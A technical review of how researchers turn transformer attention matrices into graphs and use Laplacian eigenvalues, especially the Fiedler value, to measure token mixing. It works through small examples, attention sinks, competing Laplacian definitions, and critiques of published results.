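# Attention graphs and their Laplacian spectra as measures of token mixing in transformers

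## Attention, graphs and token mixing: the background

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly passes information between token positions. This is called token mixing, and the mechanism that does it is attention. Attention produces a weight for every pair of tokens. A table of pairwise weights can also represent a graph, which is a set of points with lines between them, so the tools of graph theory apply to attention too. One of those tools is the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which summarise how well connected the graph is. Since 2025 several groups have computed these eigenvalues for language models, some to describe how the models process text and others to detect false answers.

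### What one attention step does

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network represents each token by a list of numbers called its hidden state (512 numbers in the base model), and a stack of layers revises these lists in sequence. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads (eight in the base model) that work in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each token's hidden state separately.

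Inside a head, learned matrices turn each hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score s_ij of token i for token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row:

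A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The results are positive and every row sums to 1. They form the head's attention matrix A, whose row i gives how much token i attends to each token. For each token i, the head then computes the weighted average Σ_j A_ij v_j of the value vectors.

In a small example, the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat" have single numbers as their value vectors: 0, 4 and 8. Each token has a score of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for itself and 0 for each of the other two. The exponentials of these scores are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so each token puts weight 1/2 on itself and 1/4 on each of the others.

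| Token | Value before | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| cat | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| sat | 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5 |

The original values range from 0 to 8, and the averages range from 3 to 5. Each token's number now depends on all three tokens, which is what mixing means here.

Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write a head as two separate operations. The attention matrix A mixes information across positions, while the value and output matrices act on each token's vector alone. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem to this effect and check the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. If no chain of attention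 weights leads from one stretch of text to a later token, then a small change in that stretch has no first-order effect on the later token's hidden state. The theorem does not cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with recurrent state-space layers. Those layers also carry information along the sequence, so an attention graph shows only part of the mixing in a hybrid model.

A large weight, however, does not prove that the information mattered. Xu and colleagues also proved that a head can put heavy weight on a stretch of text that the output never uses. In prompts from real programs, they found that 12–14% of the inserted pieces of text did not reach the output, although attention gives every piece at least a little weight. Any analysis of token mixing that starts from A has this limitation.

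After a further matrix transforms the weighted average, the layer adds the result to the token's existing hidden state instead of overwriting it. This is called a residual connection. Elhage and colleagues describe the hidden state as a running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. A token therefore keeps its own content by default, so the attention matrix alone gives an overestimate of how much one layer blends the tokens together.

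### The causal mask and the attention sink

The original translation model had an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every token may attend to every other, as in the table above, which suits tasks where the whole text is available from the start. The decoder produces text one token at a time, so during training it must not use tokens it has yet to predict. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a causal mask, which sets every score for a later token to minus infinity so that the softmax turns it into zero. Language models that generate text mostly keep only the decoder, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls this by far the most common type.

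The mask changes the example a good deal, even though the scores stay the same. "The" can attend only to itself, so its row becomes 1, 0, 0 and its average stays at 0. "Cat" splits its weight 1/3 to 2/3 between "the" and itself and ends at about 2.7. "Sat" attends to all three tokens and still ends at 5. All entries of A above the diagonal are zero, so information moves only from left to right.

Under the mask, every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes in graph terms. Trained models give much of their attention to this position. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured 52% of all attention going to the first token in GPT-2 Medium, an older model. Xiao and colleagues, who encountered the pattern while trying to make long-running generation more efficient, called tokens that receive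 a large share of attention whatever their content attention sinks. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), their model's prediction error rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out of its memory, and keeping just four of them brought the error back down.

Sinks seem to be more common in larger models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

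Their explanation is that sinks limit mixing. They inspected a head in Google's Gemma 7B that fires on apostrophes and found that the first token had the smallest value vector, so a head that puts its attention there adds almost nothing to the running sum. The same happens in the example if "cat" puts 0.9 on "the" and 0.1 on itself, and "sat" puts 0.9 on "the" and 0.05 on each of the others. Because the value of "the" is 0, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 2.7 and 5 under the earlier masked pattern. If "the" had a large value, the same weights would copy it into every later token. The attention matrix would be the same in both cases because it doesn't include the tokens' values.

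To test the explanation, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt and found that the change spread much further through Gemma 7B when they removed the special marker that opens the text. This comparison is a little suspect, because removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in small models they had trained with it always in first place. The Gemma result may therefore partly reflect a model that has stopped working properly. Their training runs are more convincing. Small models trained on the same amount of text developed essentially no sinks when the text came in pieces of 128 tokens and strong sinks when the pieces were longer, with comparable losses. Some researchers instead describe the sink as a place for heads with nothing to attend to, which is close to the same idea. Others think the model uses it to store information for later, which is a different explanation.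 Some recent designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes one reason to have a sink.

### Graphs and eigenvalues

A weighted graph consists of nodes joined by edges, each with a numerical weight. The degree of a node is the sum of the edge weights at that node. A cut splits the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between them. Suppose the nodes are the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat". The edge between "the" and "cat" has weight 0.6, and the other two edges have weight 0.1 each. The degrees are then 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The lightest cut separates "sat" from the other two tokens and has weight 0.2, while the other two cuts each have weight 0.7. A light cut between two large groups of tokens would be a bottleneck, and one of the main uses of graph eigenvalues is to find bottlenecks.

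A graph neural network updates each node from a weighted sum of messages from its neighbours. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, showed that the update rule of one such network, which uses attention over neighbours, matches the transformer's when every token counts as a neighbour of every other. Attention edges have a direction, unlike those in textbook graphs, and this difference matters a great deal later on. In the masked example, "sat" attends to "the" with weight 1/4, while "the" attends to "sat" with weight 0.

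An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The unmasked table shows why anyone interested in mixing would care. Multiplying by that matrix leaves the pattern (1, 1, 1) alone, so its eigenvalue is 1: averaging changes nothing when all tokens already agree. The pattern (−1, 0, 1), a contrast between "sat" and "the", shrinks to a quarter, so its eigenvalue is 1/4. The starting values are a sum of the two patterns:

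(0, 4, 8) = 4 × (1, 1, 1) + 4 × (−1, 0, 1)

One attention step keeps the shared part and cuts the contrast from 4 to 1, which gives (3, 4, 5), the averages in the table. Applying the same step again would give (3.75, 4, 4.25). The second-largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix, here 1/4, is the rate at which differences between tokens shrink under repeated averaging.

The residual connection slows this down. In the simple case where the hidden states equal the values and the head adds its averages to them unchanged, the new hidden states are (3, 8, 13), or 8 × (1, 1, 1) + 5 × (−1, 0, 1). The contrast was as large as the shared part before the step. It is now five eighths the size of the shared part, compared with a quarter under pure averaging.

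This behaviour depends on symmetry. A symmetric matrix, where entry ij equals entry ji, has only real eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to each other. Real attention matrices are almost never symmetric, so most work in this field first averages the weights in the two directions of each edge and then forms the Laplacian, which is the degree matrix minus the weight matrix.

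### Where the idea came from

In *Algebraic connectivity of graphs*, Fiedler (1973) gave the name "algebraic connectivity" to the second-smallest eigenvalue of a graph's Laplacian and noted that it is zero exactly when the graph is not connected. The paper deals with undirected graphs without weights, and a closing remark credits Anderson and Morley with reaching some of the results in 1971. The view of transformers as graph networks developed separately. *My Body is a Cage* (2020), a paper on control, states this view and credits Battaglia and colleagues (2018). Work combining the two ideas appeared in 2025. In February, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, fed Laplacian eigenvalues to a classifier that flags hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers. In October, Noël (2025), in *Training-Free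 Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, tracked Fiedler's eigenvalue through the layers of three models as sentences in 20 languages were changed from active to passive. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) applied similar measures to mathematical reasoning, and *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) applied them to image models. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) objects that Laplacian eigenvalues depend on the length of the text and sets out limits on what any symmetric measure can detect.

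Papers in this literature often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hallucinated answer, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

Cohen's d measures the difference between two groups' means in units of their pooled standard deviation. If valid proofs average 12 on some measure and invalid ones 10, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, d is 0.5.

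### The question

Noël uses a single endpoint per layer, which discards most of the detail in the attention weights. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers and 16,128 heads. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each head produces about half a million weights that the mask does not force to zero, or some eight billion for the whole model. One eigenvalue per layer reduces these to 126 numbers. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of this eigenvalue, that a high value means the tokens form a well-integrated whole and a low value means they fall into isolated clusters. Graph theorists have tended to be more cautious. In a survey, de Abreu (2007) called the same eigenvalue a good measure of connectedness "to a certain extent". Fiedler's test for whether a graph is connected adds little here, because softmax weights are never exactly zero where the mask allows attention, so a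 full attention graph always passes. Only the size of the eigenvalue can be informative, and it is computed on a graph whose edges have lost their direction and in which one token may hold most of the weight. This leaves open how much a single number per layer can show about the way tokens mix.

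## Turning an attention matrix into a graph and a Laplacian

Researchers use the name "Laplacian of the attention graph" for at least four different matrices, though papers on attention spectra tend to refer to it as if there were only one. The same attention weights give different eigenvalues in each matrix, and for one of the four, the eigenvalues do not measure connectivity.

A head with four tokens and a causal mask shows the differences. The first token can attend only to itself. Each later token puts half of its attention on the first token and half on itself, so the first token is a mild attention sink.

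| Reading token | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The zeros above the diagonal come from the mask. Those below it stand for weights too small to matter.

### The combinatorial Laplacian

Noël replaces each head's attention matrix A with (A + Aᵀ)/2, which drops the direction of every edge. Averaging these matrices over the heads of a layer gives W, and the Laplacian is L = D − W, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. *Geometry of Reason* uses the same construction.

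In the example, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each have an edge of weight 1/4 to token 1 and no edges to each other. If self-attention counts as an edge from a token to itself (a self-loop), token 1 has degree 1 + 3/4 = 7/4 and the others have degree 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Subtracting W from the diagonal matrix of degrees cancels the self-attention, which leaves 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4 on the diagonal of L.

The eigenvalues of L are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, so the Fiedler value λ2, the second smallest, is 1/4. One of its eigenvectors is (0, 1, −1, 0), a contrast between tokens 2 and 3.

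Self-attention still affects the Laplacian indirectly, because the more a token attends to itself, the less it attends to other tokens. If tokens 2, 3 and 4 each placed 0.9 of their attention on token 1, the edges would have weight 0.45 and λ2 would rise to 0.45.

The causal mask also limits how large λ2 can get. No other token attends to the last one, so the last token's edge weights are half the weights in its own row and add up to at most 1/2. By a standard bound, λ2 in a graph with n nodes is at most n/(n − 1) times the smallest degree, not counting self-loops. The limit for a causal model is therefore about 0.5 on a long text. An encoder without a mask can reach 1 by spreading every token's attention evenly. A λ2 of 0.45 is therefore close to the limit for a causal model but less than half of what an encoder can reach.

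### The normalised Laplacian

Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, studied how language models continue sequences of numbers written as text. Their inputs ranged from 100 to 2,000 tokens. They built W in the same way, with a plain average over heads, but took λ2 from the normalised Laplacian I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2) so that they could compare its values across graph sizes and degree scales. The eigenvalues of this Laplacian always lie between 0 and 2, and multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change them.

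In the example, tokens 2 and 3 each have a total degree of 3/4, of which 1/4 goes to another token, so λ2 is now 1/3. Self-attention no longer cancels, because it stays in the degree that the calculation divides by. If an implementation set the diagonal to zero before normalising, both degrees would fall to 1/4, and λ2 would be 1 however weak the sink was.

Bao and colleagues also exclude special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, and rescale each row to sum to 1 again. Excluding them often removes the largest sink. Without token 1, each remaining token in the example attends only to itself, so the graph becomes disconnected and λ2 drops from 1/3 to 0. The drop would be smaller in real heads, which have other connections, but keeping or removing the opening token can matter more than the choice of Laplacian.

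Normalising does not always make texts of different lengths comparable. Suppose every token after the first gives half its attention to itself and half to the token before it. The combinatorial λ2 of this chain is 0.15 for 4 tokens and 0.00025 for 100. Normalising hardly changes the second figure, since every token except the first and last already has degree 1. The sink pattern, by contrast, has the same λ2 at any length under either Laplacian. The effect of length therefore depends on the heads' attention patterns, and no fixed correction can remove it for all of them. *Self-Attention as Transport* reports a correlation of 0.78 between λ2 and text length in GPT-2. Dividing by the square root of the length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.61.

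Bao and colleagues use the normalised Laplacian, but they still analyse the hidden states with the eigenvectors of the combinatorial Laplacian of the same graph.

### Queries and keys as separate nodes

*Self-Attention as Transport* represents each token with two nodes, one as a query and one as a key, instead of averaging A with its transpose. An edge of weight A_ij joins query i to key j. The construction also works when the numbers of queries and keys differ, as when a decoder attends to an encoder's output.

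The next step divides the weights by the degrees on both sides:

M = D_Q^(−1/2) A D_K^(−1/2)

D_Q holds the row sums of A, which are all 1, and D_K holds the column sums, which are the total attention each token receives. The normalised Laplacian of the eight-node graph has the eigenvalues 1 − σ_i and 1 + σ_i, where the σ_i are the singular values of M. The largest singular value is always 1, which gives the eigenvalue 0 that every Laplacian has. The second-smallest eigenvalue is therefore 1 − σ_2.

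In the example, token 1 receives 5/2 in total attention and each of the others receives 1/2. The singular values are 1, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.45, so 1 − σ2 is 0.29. Transposing M doesn't change its singular values, so direction is lost here too, although the graph itself records which token attends to which.

A token's attention to itself is now an ordinary edge between its two copies. If every token attends only to itself, the graph consists of separate pairs and 1 − σ2 is 0. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the whole text, without a mask, 1 − σ2 is 1. Every token receives the same total attention in both cases, so 1 − σ2 depends on more than those totals.

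A head can also be connected in the symmetrised graph but disconnected in the two-sided one. If each token attends only to the token before it, the symmetrised graph is an unbroken chain. In the two-sided graph, query 4 connects only to key 3 and query 3 only to key 2, and no path joins these pairs. The two-sided graph better reflects a single attention step, in which token 4 receives nothing from token 2. The chain becomes relevant when the same pattern repeats over several layers.

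Dividing by attention received can change results considerably. *Self-Attention as Transport* counts the heads for which some split of the text into an earlier and a later part has a conductance below 1/5. Conductance is the weight crossing the split divided by the total degree on the smaller side. In GPT-2, 18–19% of heads fell below 1/5 with the raw weights, and roughly 36–42% did after degree normalisation. The ranking of the three architectures compared stayed the same.

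### Attention received minus self-attention

Binkowski and colleagues feed their hallucination classifier with a method called LapEigvals, which uses L = D − A without any symmetrisation. They also define the degree differently, as the average attention that a token receives:

d_i = (Σ_u A_ui) / (number of tokens that attend to i)

The sum includes the token's attention to itself. Under a causal mask, A is lower triangular, and so is D − A. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so they can be read off without an eigendecomposition. Each eigenvalue is d_i − A_ii, the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself.

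In the example, token 1 receives a total attention of 5/2 from four tokens, an average of 0.625. Its self-attention is 1, so its eigenvalue is 0.625 − 1 = −0.375. The other three tokens have eigenvalues of −0.33, −0.25 and 0.

Unlike the Laplacian of an undirected graph, this matrix can have negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalue 0 also has a different meaning. In the combinatorial Laplacian, a second zero eigenvalue means that the graph is disconnected. Here, the last token's eigenvalue is always 0 because no other token attends to it, so the two terms cancel.

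Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because they suspected that hallucinations come with a bottleneck in information flow. Their Laplacian's eigenvalues can't show such a bottleneck directly, because they depend on the off-diagonal attention weights only through column averages. Two heads with the same averages and the same self-attention have identical eigenvalues, even if one graph is connected and the other is not. The method could still detect hallucinations, but its success would not be evidence for the bottleneck explanation.

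*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that the average attention a token receives is the standard score for attention sinks. The LapEigvals eigenvalues are these sink scores minus self-attention. The subtraction matters most for the first token, whose self-attention is always 1, so its eigenvalue cannot rise above 0 however strong a sink it is. Because LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues of each head, the first token, which is usually the sink, can drop out of the features if enough other tokens have positive eigenvalues.

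In their published definition of LapEigvals, Binkowski and colleagues do not symmetrise the attention matrix, and each degree is an average that cannot exceed 1. *Self-Attention as Transport* describes LapEigvals as relying on symmetrised spectra and on a degree matrix whose trace grows with text length, which does not fit that definition well. Text length still affects the degrees. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token receives an average attention of 0.52 in a text of 4 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 100.

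### Averaging the heads

Noël and Bao et al. both combine all the heads of a layer into one graph before computing eigenvalues. Noël's default is "mass-weighted" averaging, in which a head's weight is proportional to the sum of all entries in its attention matrix. In ordinary attention, each of the N rows sums to 1, so the total is N for every head and this is the same as plain averaging. *Geometry of Reason* acknowledges this but keeps the formula for the sake of sparse attention variants.

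Averaging attention over heads can produce a connected graph even when each head's graph is disconnected. Suppose that in one head token 3 puts half of its attention on token 1, token 4 puts half on token 2, and all remaining attention stays on the token itself. The graph consists of two separate pairs, so λ2 is 0. A second head swaps the sources, so token 3 attends to token 2 and token 4 to token 1, and its λ2 is also 0. The average of the two heads has four edges of weight 1/8 that form a ring, and its λ2 is 1/4, the same as the sink head's.

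| Measure | Sink head | Either split head | Average of the two split heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ2, combinatorial Laplacian | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| λ2, normalised Laplacian | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 − σ2, two-sided graph | 0.29 | 0 | 0.18 |
| LapEigvals eigenvalues | −0.38, −0.33, −0.25, 0 | −0.63, −0.50, −0.25, 0 | −0.63, −0.50, −0.25, 0 |

The sink head is better connected than the averaged pair when measured by the normalised Laplacian or the two-sided graph, but the combinatorial Laplacian does not distinguish them. LapEigvals gives the same eigenvalues for the disconnected heads as for their connected average.

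For the combinatorial Laplacian, the λ2 of the averaged graph is at least as large as the average of the heads' own λ2 values, so any error is an overestimate. This is because λ2 is the smallest value of xᵀLx over all unit vectors x whose entries sum to zero. Each head's value can be minimized by a different x, but the λ2 of the averaged graph is computed with a single x for all heads. A low value for a layer therefore means that its heads are poorly connected on average, but a high value does not guarantee that any head is well connected.

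The averaged graph is reasonable for studying which routes a layer offers, because the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads and a token can receive information through any of them. It is a poor description of what individual heads do. It also gives a head that adds almost nothing to the hidden states the same weight as one that adds a lot.

The alternative is to compute eigenvalues for each head and combine them afterwards. LapEigvals passes the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer to its classifier. *Self-Attention as Transport* summarises the spread across heads using, for example, the standard deviation of σ2 or the average conductance of the most extreme quarter of heads.

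Some evidence suggests that differences between heads are useful. In the 2026 paper on sinks, Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten largest sink scores from each head of Llama 3.2 3B, giving 6,720 features. With a sparsity penalty, the classifier kept between 38 and 228 features, depending on the dataset. The penalty exaggerates this concentration. A second method of measuring importance spread it over more features, though the top-ranked features were largely the same under both methods. If a signal comes mainly from a few heads, averaging over all the heads in a layer is likely to dilute it.

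### Do the choices change published results?

*Geometry of Reason* compares several Laplacians and ways of combining heads on Llama 3.1 8B, using the effect size d between valid and invalid proofs. The combinatorial Laplacian with mass-weighted heads gives a d of 3.00, compared with 2.88 for the symmetric normalised Laplacian and 2.81 for the random-walk Laplacian I − D^(−1)W. Uniform head weights give 2.91, and an option labelled "max-head only" gives 2.54. Accuracy ranges from 91.4% to 94.1%.

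These differences are small compared with the effect itself, but we can infer little about λ2 from them. The comparison uses the paper's best metric for this model, the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) at layer 30, which measures how much of the hidden states' energy lies in the upper half of the Laplacian's eigenvectors. HFER could easily stay stable under a change that moves λ2 substantially.

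Uniform and mass-weighted averaging are the same operation, so 2.91 and 3.00 should be equal. Something else must have varied between the two runs, and the 0.09 gap is nearly as large as the gap between the combinatorial and the symmetric normalised Laplacian.

Noël's 2025 study of active and passive sentences checked the change in λ2 between the two versions of a sentence. Two of the checks could not have failed. One compares uniform with mass-weighted heads. The other compares the random-walk with the symmetric normalised Laplacian, which always have identical eigenvalues, although their eigenvectors differ. Noël reports slight shifts in magnitude between these two Laplacians, which can only come from the implementation.

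Switching from the default to a symmetric normalised Laplacian with uniform head weights did not reverse the sign of the changes in λ2, and head weights fitted to held-out data led to the same conclusions for the early layers. These results support the comparison between matched sentences, whose lengths Noël kept within two tokens of each other where feasible, but they don't show that λ2 is comparable between long and short texts.

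It is also not always clear which Laplacian produced a published number. For the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, *Geometry of Reason* gives a mean λ2 of 0.547 over 154 valid proofs, and 0.530 over 40 proofs with deleted steps or wrong lemmas. The combinatorial λ2 of a causal model cannot exceed 0.51 for a text of 50 or more tokens. Only 91 of the 454 proofs in the dataset are shorter than 50 tokens, and they would have to be only a few tokens long to raise the mean to 0.547. The reported values are therefore too high for the combinatorial Laplacian, which is the paper's stated default. A normalised Laplacian could easily give such values, and the code probably computed one.

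## What the Fiedler value measures in an attention graph

The limit of about 0.5 on λ2 in causal models follows from the formula that defines λ2. The same formula shows when λ2 is zero and why two very different attention patterns can have the same λ2. Here, L is the combinatorial Laplacian D − W unless another is named.

### λ2 as a minimum

Give each token i a number x_i, so that the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to one. Then λ2 is the smallest value this sum can take:

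λ2 = min Σ_{i<j} W_ij (x_i − x_j)²

The sum is xᵀLx written out edge by edge. If the numbers did not have to add up to zero, every token could have the same number and the minimum would be zero for any graph. An edge adds a lot to the sum if it is heavy and its two tokens have very different numbers. The assignment that minimizes the sum therefore gives similar numbers to tokens joined by heavy edges and puts the large differences across light edges.

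In the small graph from earlier, the edge between "the" and "cat" has weight 0.6, and the other two edges each have weight 0.1. The best numbers are proportional to 1 for "the", 1 for "cat" and −2 for "sat". The heavy edge adds nothing, and each light edge adds 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. Dividing the total of 1.8 by the sum of the squares, 6, gives λ2 = 0.3.

The formula also gives a short proof that λ2 is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. If the graph splits into two pieces with no weight between them, we can assign the same positive number to every token in one piece and the same negative number to every token in the other. Every term is then zero, because the difference is zero within a piece and the weight is zero between pieces, so λ2 = 0.

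Suppose λ2 = 0. No term can be negative, so every term is zero, and any two tokens with an edge between them have the same number. If the graph were connected, a path of edges would link every pair of tokens, so all tokens would have the same number. That number would have to be 0 because the numbers add up to zero, but then their squares could not add up to one. The graph is therefore disconnected.

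*Geometry of Reason* also cites Fiedler's result that λ2 is at most the vertex connectivity, which is the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects a graph. The bound doesn't help with attention graphs, because every pair of tokens has an edge and removing tokens never disconnects the graph.

### The Fiedler vector

The numbers that achieve the minimum form the Fiedler vector. Grouping the tokens by the sign of their numbers gives one way to cut the graph in two. In the example, the vector is (1, 1, −2), so this method separates "sat" from the other two tokens, which is also the lightest cut.

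To see the connection with cuts, allow x only two values, one on a group S of s tokens and the other on the remaining N − s. The sum then equals N × cut(S) / (s(N − s)), where cut(S) is the total weight of the edges leaving the group. Since λ2 is the minimum over all choices of x, every cut gives an upper bound:

λ2 ≤ N × cut(S) / (s(N − s))

The denominator is largest when the groups are equal in size, so the formula favours balanced cuts. The entries of the Fiedler vector can take more than two values, which makes the vector easy to compute, but splitting the tokens by the signs of their entries may not give the best cut. The Cheeger inequality limits how far the Fiedler value can differ from the value of the best cut.

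### Five patterns with exact answers

For some simple attention patterns, λ2 has an exact formula.

| Attention pattern | λ2 | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token reads all tokens evenly, no mask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equal blocks, with 5% of attention crossing | 2 × 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Every token reads only the previous one | 1 − cos(π/N) | 0.049 | 0.000005 |
| Every token reads itself and all earlier tokens evenly | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
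| Every token reads only the first | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first pattern every edge has weight 1/N, and the sum comes to 1 whatever numbers the tokens have, so all cuts are equally good. A value of 1 is also close to the highest any attention graph can have. The diagonal entries of L add up to at most N, and so do its eigenvalues. One eigenvalue is 0, so the smallest of the other N − 1 is at most N/(N − 1).

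In the second pattern, each token spreads a share ε of its attention evenly over the other block and the rest evenly over its own. The Fiedler vector is positive on one block and negative on the other, and λ2 is 2ε for any ε up to 1/2. The attention matrix is symmetric, so all degrees are 1 and λ2 = 1 − μ2, where μ2 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix. λ2 therefore measures mixing directly, as the fraction by which each round of averaging shrinks the difference between the two blocks' means. With ε = 0.05, the difference shrinks by 10% each round.

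The third pattern is a chain in which every edge has weight 1/2. The first token has no predecessor, so it reads itself. The Fiedler vector follows a cosine curve that falls from the start of the text to the end and changes sign in the middle. For long texts, λ2 is about π²/(2N²), so doubling the length divides it by four.

A low λ2 can mean either that the text splits into groups or that information moves in short steps. *Spectral Archaeology* follows the usual interpretation, that a low value means isolated clusters, but the chain has a low λ2 with no clusters and no weak link. Two blocks would have the same λ2 as a chain of 1,000 tokens if only about one part in 400,000 of their attention crossed between them. Trained models do contain heads that mostly read the previous token, as Elhage and colleagues describe. The Fiedler vector helps distinguish blocks from a chain, since it changes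 abruptly between blocks but gradually along a chain.

### Two opposite patterns with the same value

The last two patterns both obey the causal mask, and λ2 is 1/2 for both.

When every token reads itself and all earlier tokens evenly, token i gives each of them 1/i of its attention. After symmetrisation, the edge between two tokens has weight 1/(2m), where m is the position of the later one. The eigenvectors have a simple form. For each k from 2 to N, give the first k − 1 tokens the number 1, token k the number −(k − 1), and all later tokens 0. Multiplying by L rescales this vector by

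(1 + H_N − H_k) / 2

where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is the k-th harmonic number. For tokens after k, the contributions from the earlier tokens cancel, so their entries stay at 0. For a token before k, the edge to token k contributes k/(2k) = 1/2, and the edges to the tokens after k contribute (H_N − H_k)/2. The entry for token k works out to the same multiple.

With four tokens, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.79, 0.63 and 0.50. For any N, the smallest belongs to k = N and equals 1/2. Its eigenvector contrasts the last token with all the others, so even in this well-connected pattern, λ2 depends on how strongly a single token is connected to the rest.

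When every token attends only to the first, the graph is a star whose edges all have weight 1/2. The nonzero Laplacian eigenvalues for N tokens are 1/2, which occurs N − 2 times, and N/2, which occurs once, so λ2 is 1/2 for three or more tokens. Any nonzero vector that assigns 0 to the first token and values that sum to 0 to the later tokens is a valid Fiedler vector. Software returns an arbitrary one of these, so its signs are not meaningful.

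The two heads produce very different outputs. If "the", "cat" and "sat" have the values 0, 4 and 8, the head that spreads its causal attention evenly outputs 0, 2 and 4, and "sat" receives something from every token. The head that reads only the first token outputs 0, 0 and 0, because it takes nothing from "cat" or "sat". *Geometry of Reason* describes a higher λ2 as a sign of more efficient information flow, but that can't be right for both heads.

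The normalised Laplacian does separate even causal attention from the star, but it oddly ranks the star higher. The star's Fiedler value is 1 at any length, while the value for even causal attention is always below 1 (0.56 for three tokens). A head that passes on one token's content therefore scores higher than a head that passes on every token's.

### How a sink sets λ2

Real sink heads fall between these extremes. If every later token puts a share p of its attention on the first token and the rest on itself and a few neighbours, λ2 is close to p/2 in a long text, whatever the local attention looks like.

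The edges to the first token form a star with its weights multiplied by p. An unscaled star contributes at least 1/2 for any choice of numbers, and local edges can only add to the sum, so λ2 is at least p/2. The sum comes close to this minimum when the first token has the number 0 and the other numbers fall slowly along the text, as in the chain, because neighbours then have almost the same number and the local edges add almost nothing.

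*From Attention to Activation* found a 52% sink share in GPT-2 Medium. With that share, λ2 would be about 0.26 on a long text if the rest of the attention were local. Noël's method averages the heads before computing λ2, so the result is the same whether every head has a 52% sink share or half the heads attend almost entirely to the first token. With the normalised Laplacian, λ2 would be p/(2 − p), where p is the sink share, which gives 0.35.

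These figures are only rough guides, because tokens in trained models don't attend only to the sink and their neighbors. Still, the calculation suggests that in a layer with strong sinks, λ2 may track the size of the sink more closely than it tracks exchange among the other tokens. If Barbero and colleagues are right that sinks limit mixing, a layer that mixes very little could even have a high λ2.

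λ2 does distinguish some patterns that simpler statistics confuse. Attention entropy measures how widely each token spreads its attention. It is zero if every token reads only the first, and also zero if every token reads only itself, but λ2 is 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second. *Spectral Archaeology* gives an example from layer 2 of Microsoft's Phi-3, where active sentences have a mean λ2 of 0.90 and passive ones 0.14. Mean entropy also falls, from 1.134 to 0.247, which is roughly the difference between spreading attention evenly over three tokens and putting nearly all of it on one. The low λ2 adds that the tokens are not all reading the same one, since a shared target would connect them.

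Cohen's d for the contrast is 8.42 with λ2 and 4.12 with entropy. The paper describes the standard statistics as failing here, which is too strong for an effect of 4.12. The results support only the narrower claim that λ2 separates the two groups better than entropy in one layer of one model.

### The causal ceiling and the published values

The cut bound turns the rough limit of 0.5 for causal models into a precise ceiling. The last token's edges to the others add up to at most 1/2, so with that token alone in the group S, the bound becomes

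λ2 ≤ N / (2(N − 1))

A head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens and never to the current one reaches this value exactly, so the bound can't be improved. The bound also holds for any weighted average of heads, because the average is itself a causal matrix whose rows sum to 1. It is 0.75 for 3 tokens, 0.56 for 10 and 0.505 for 100.

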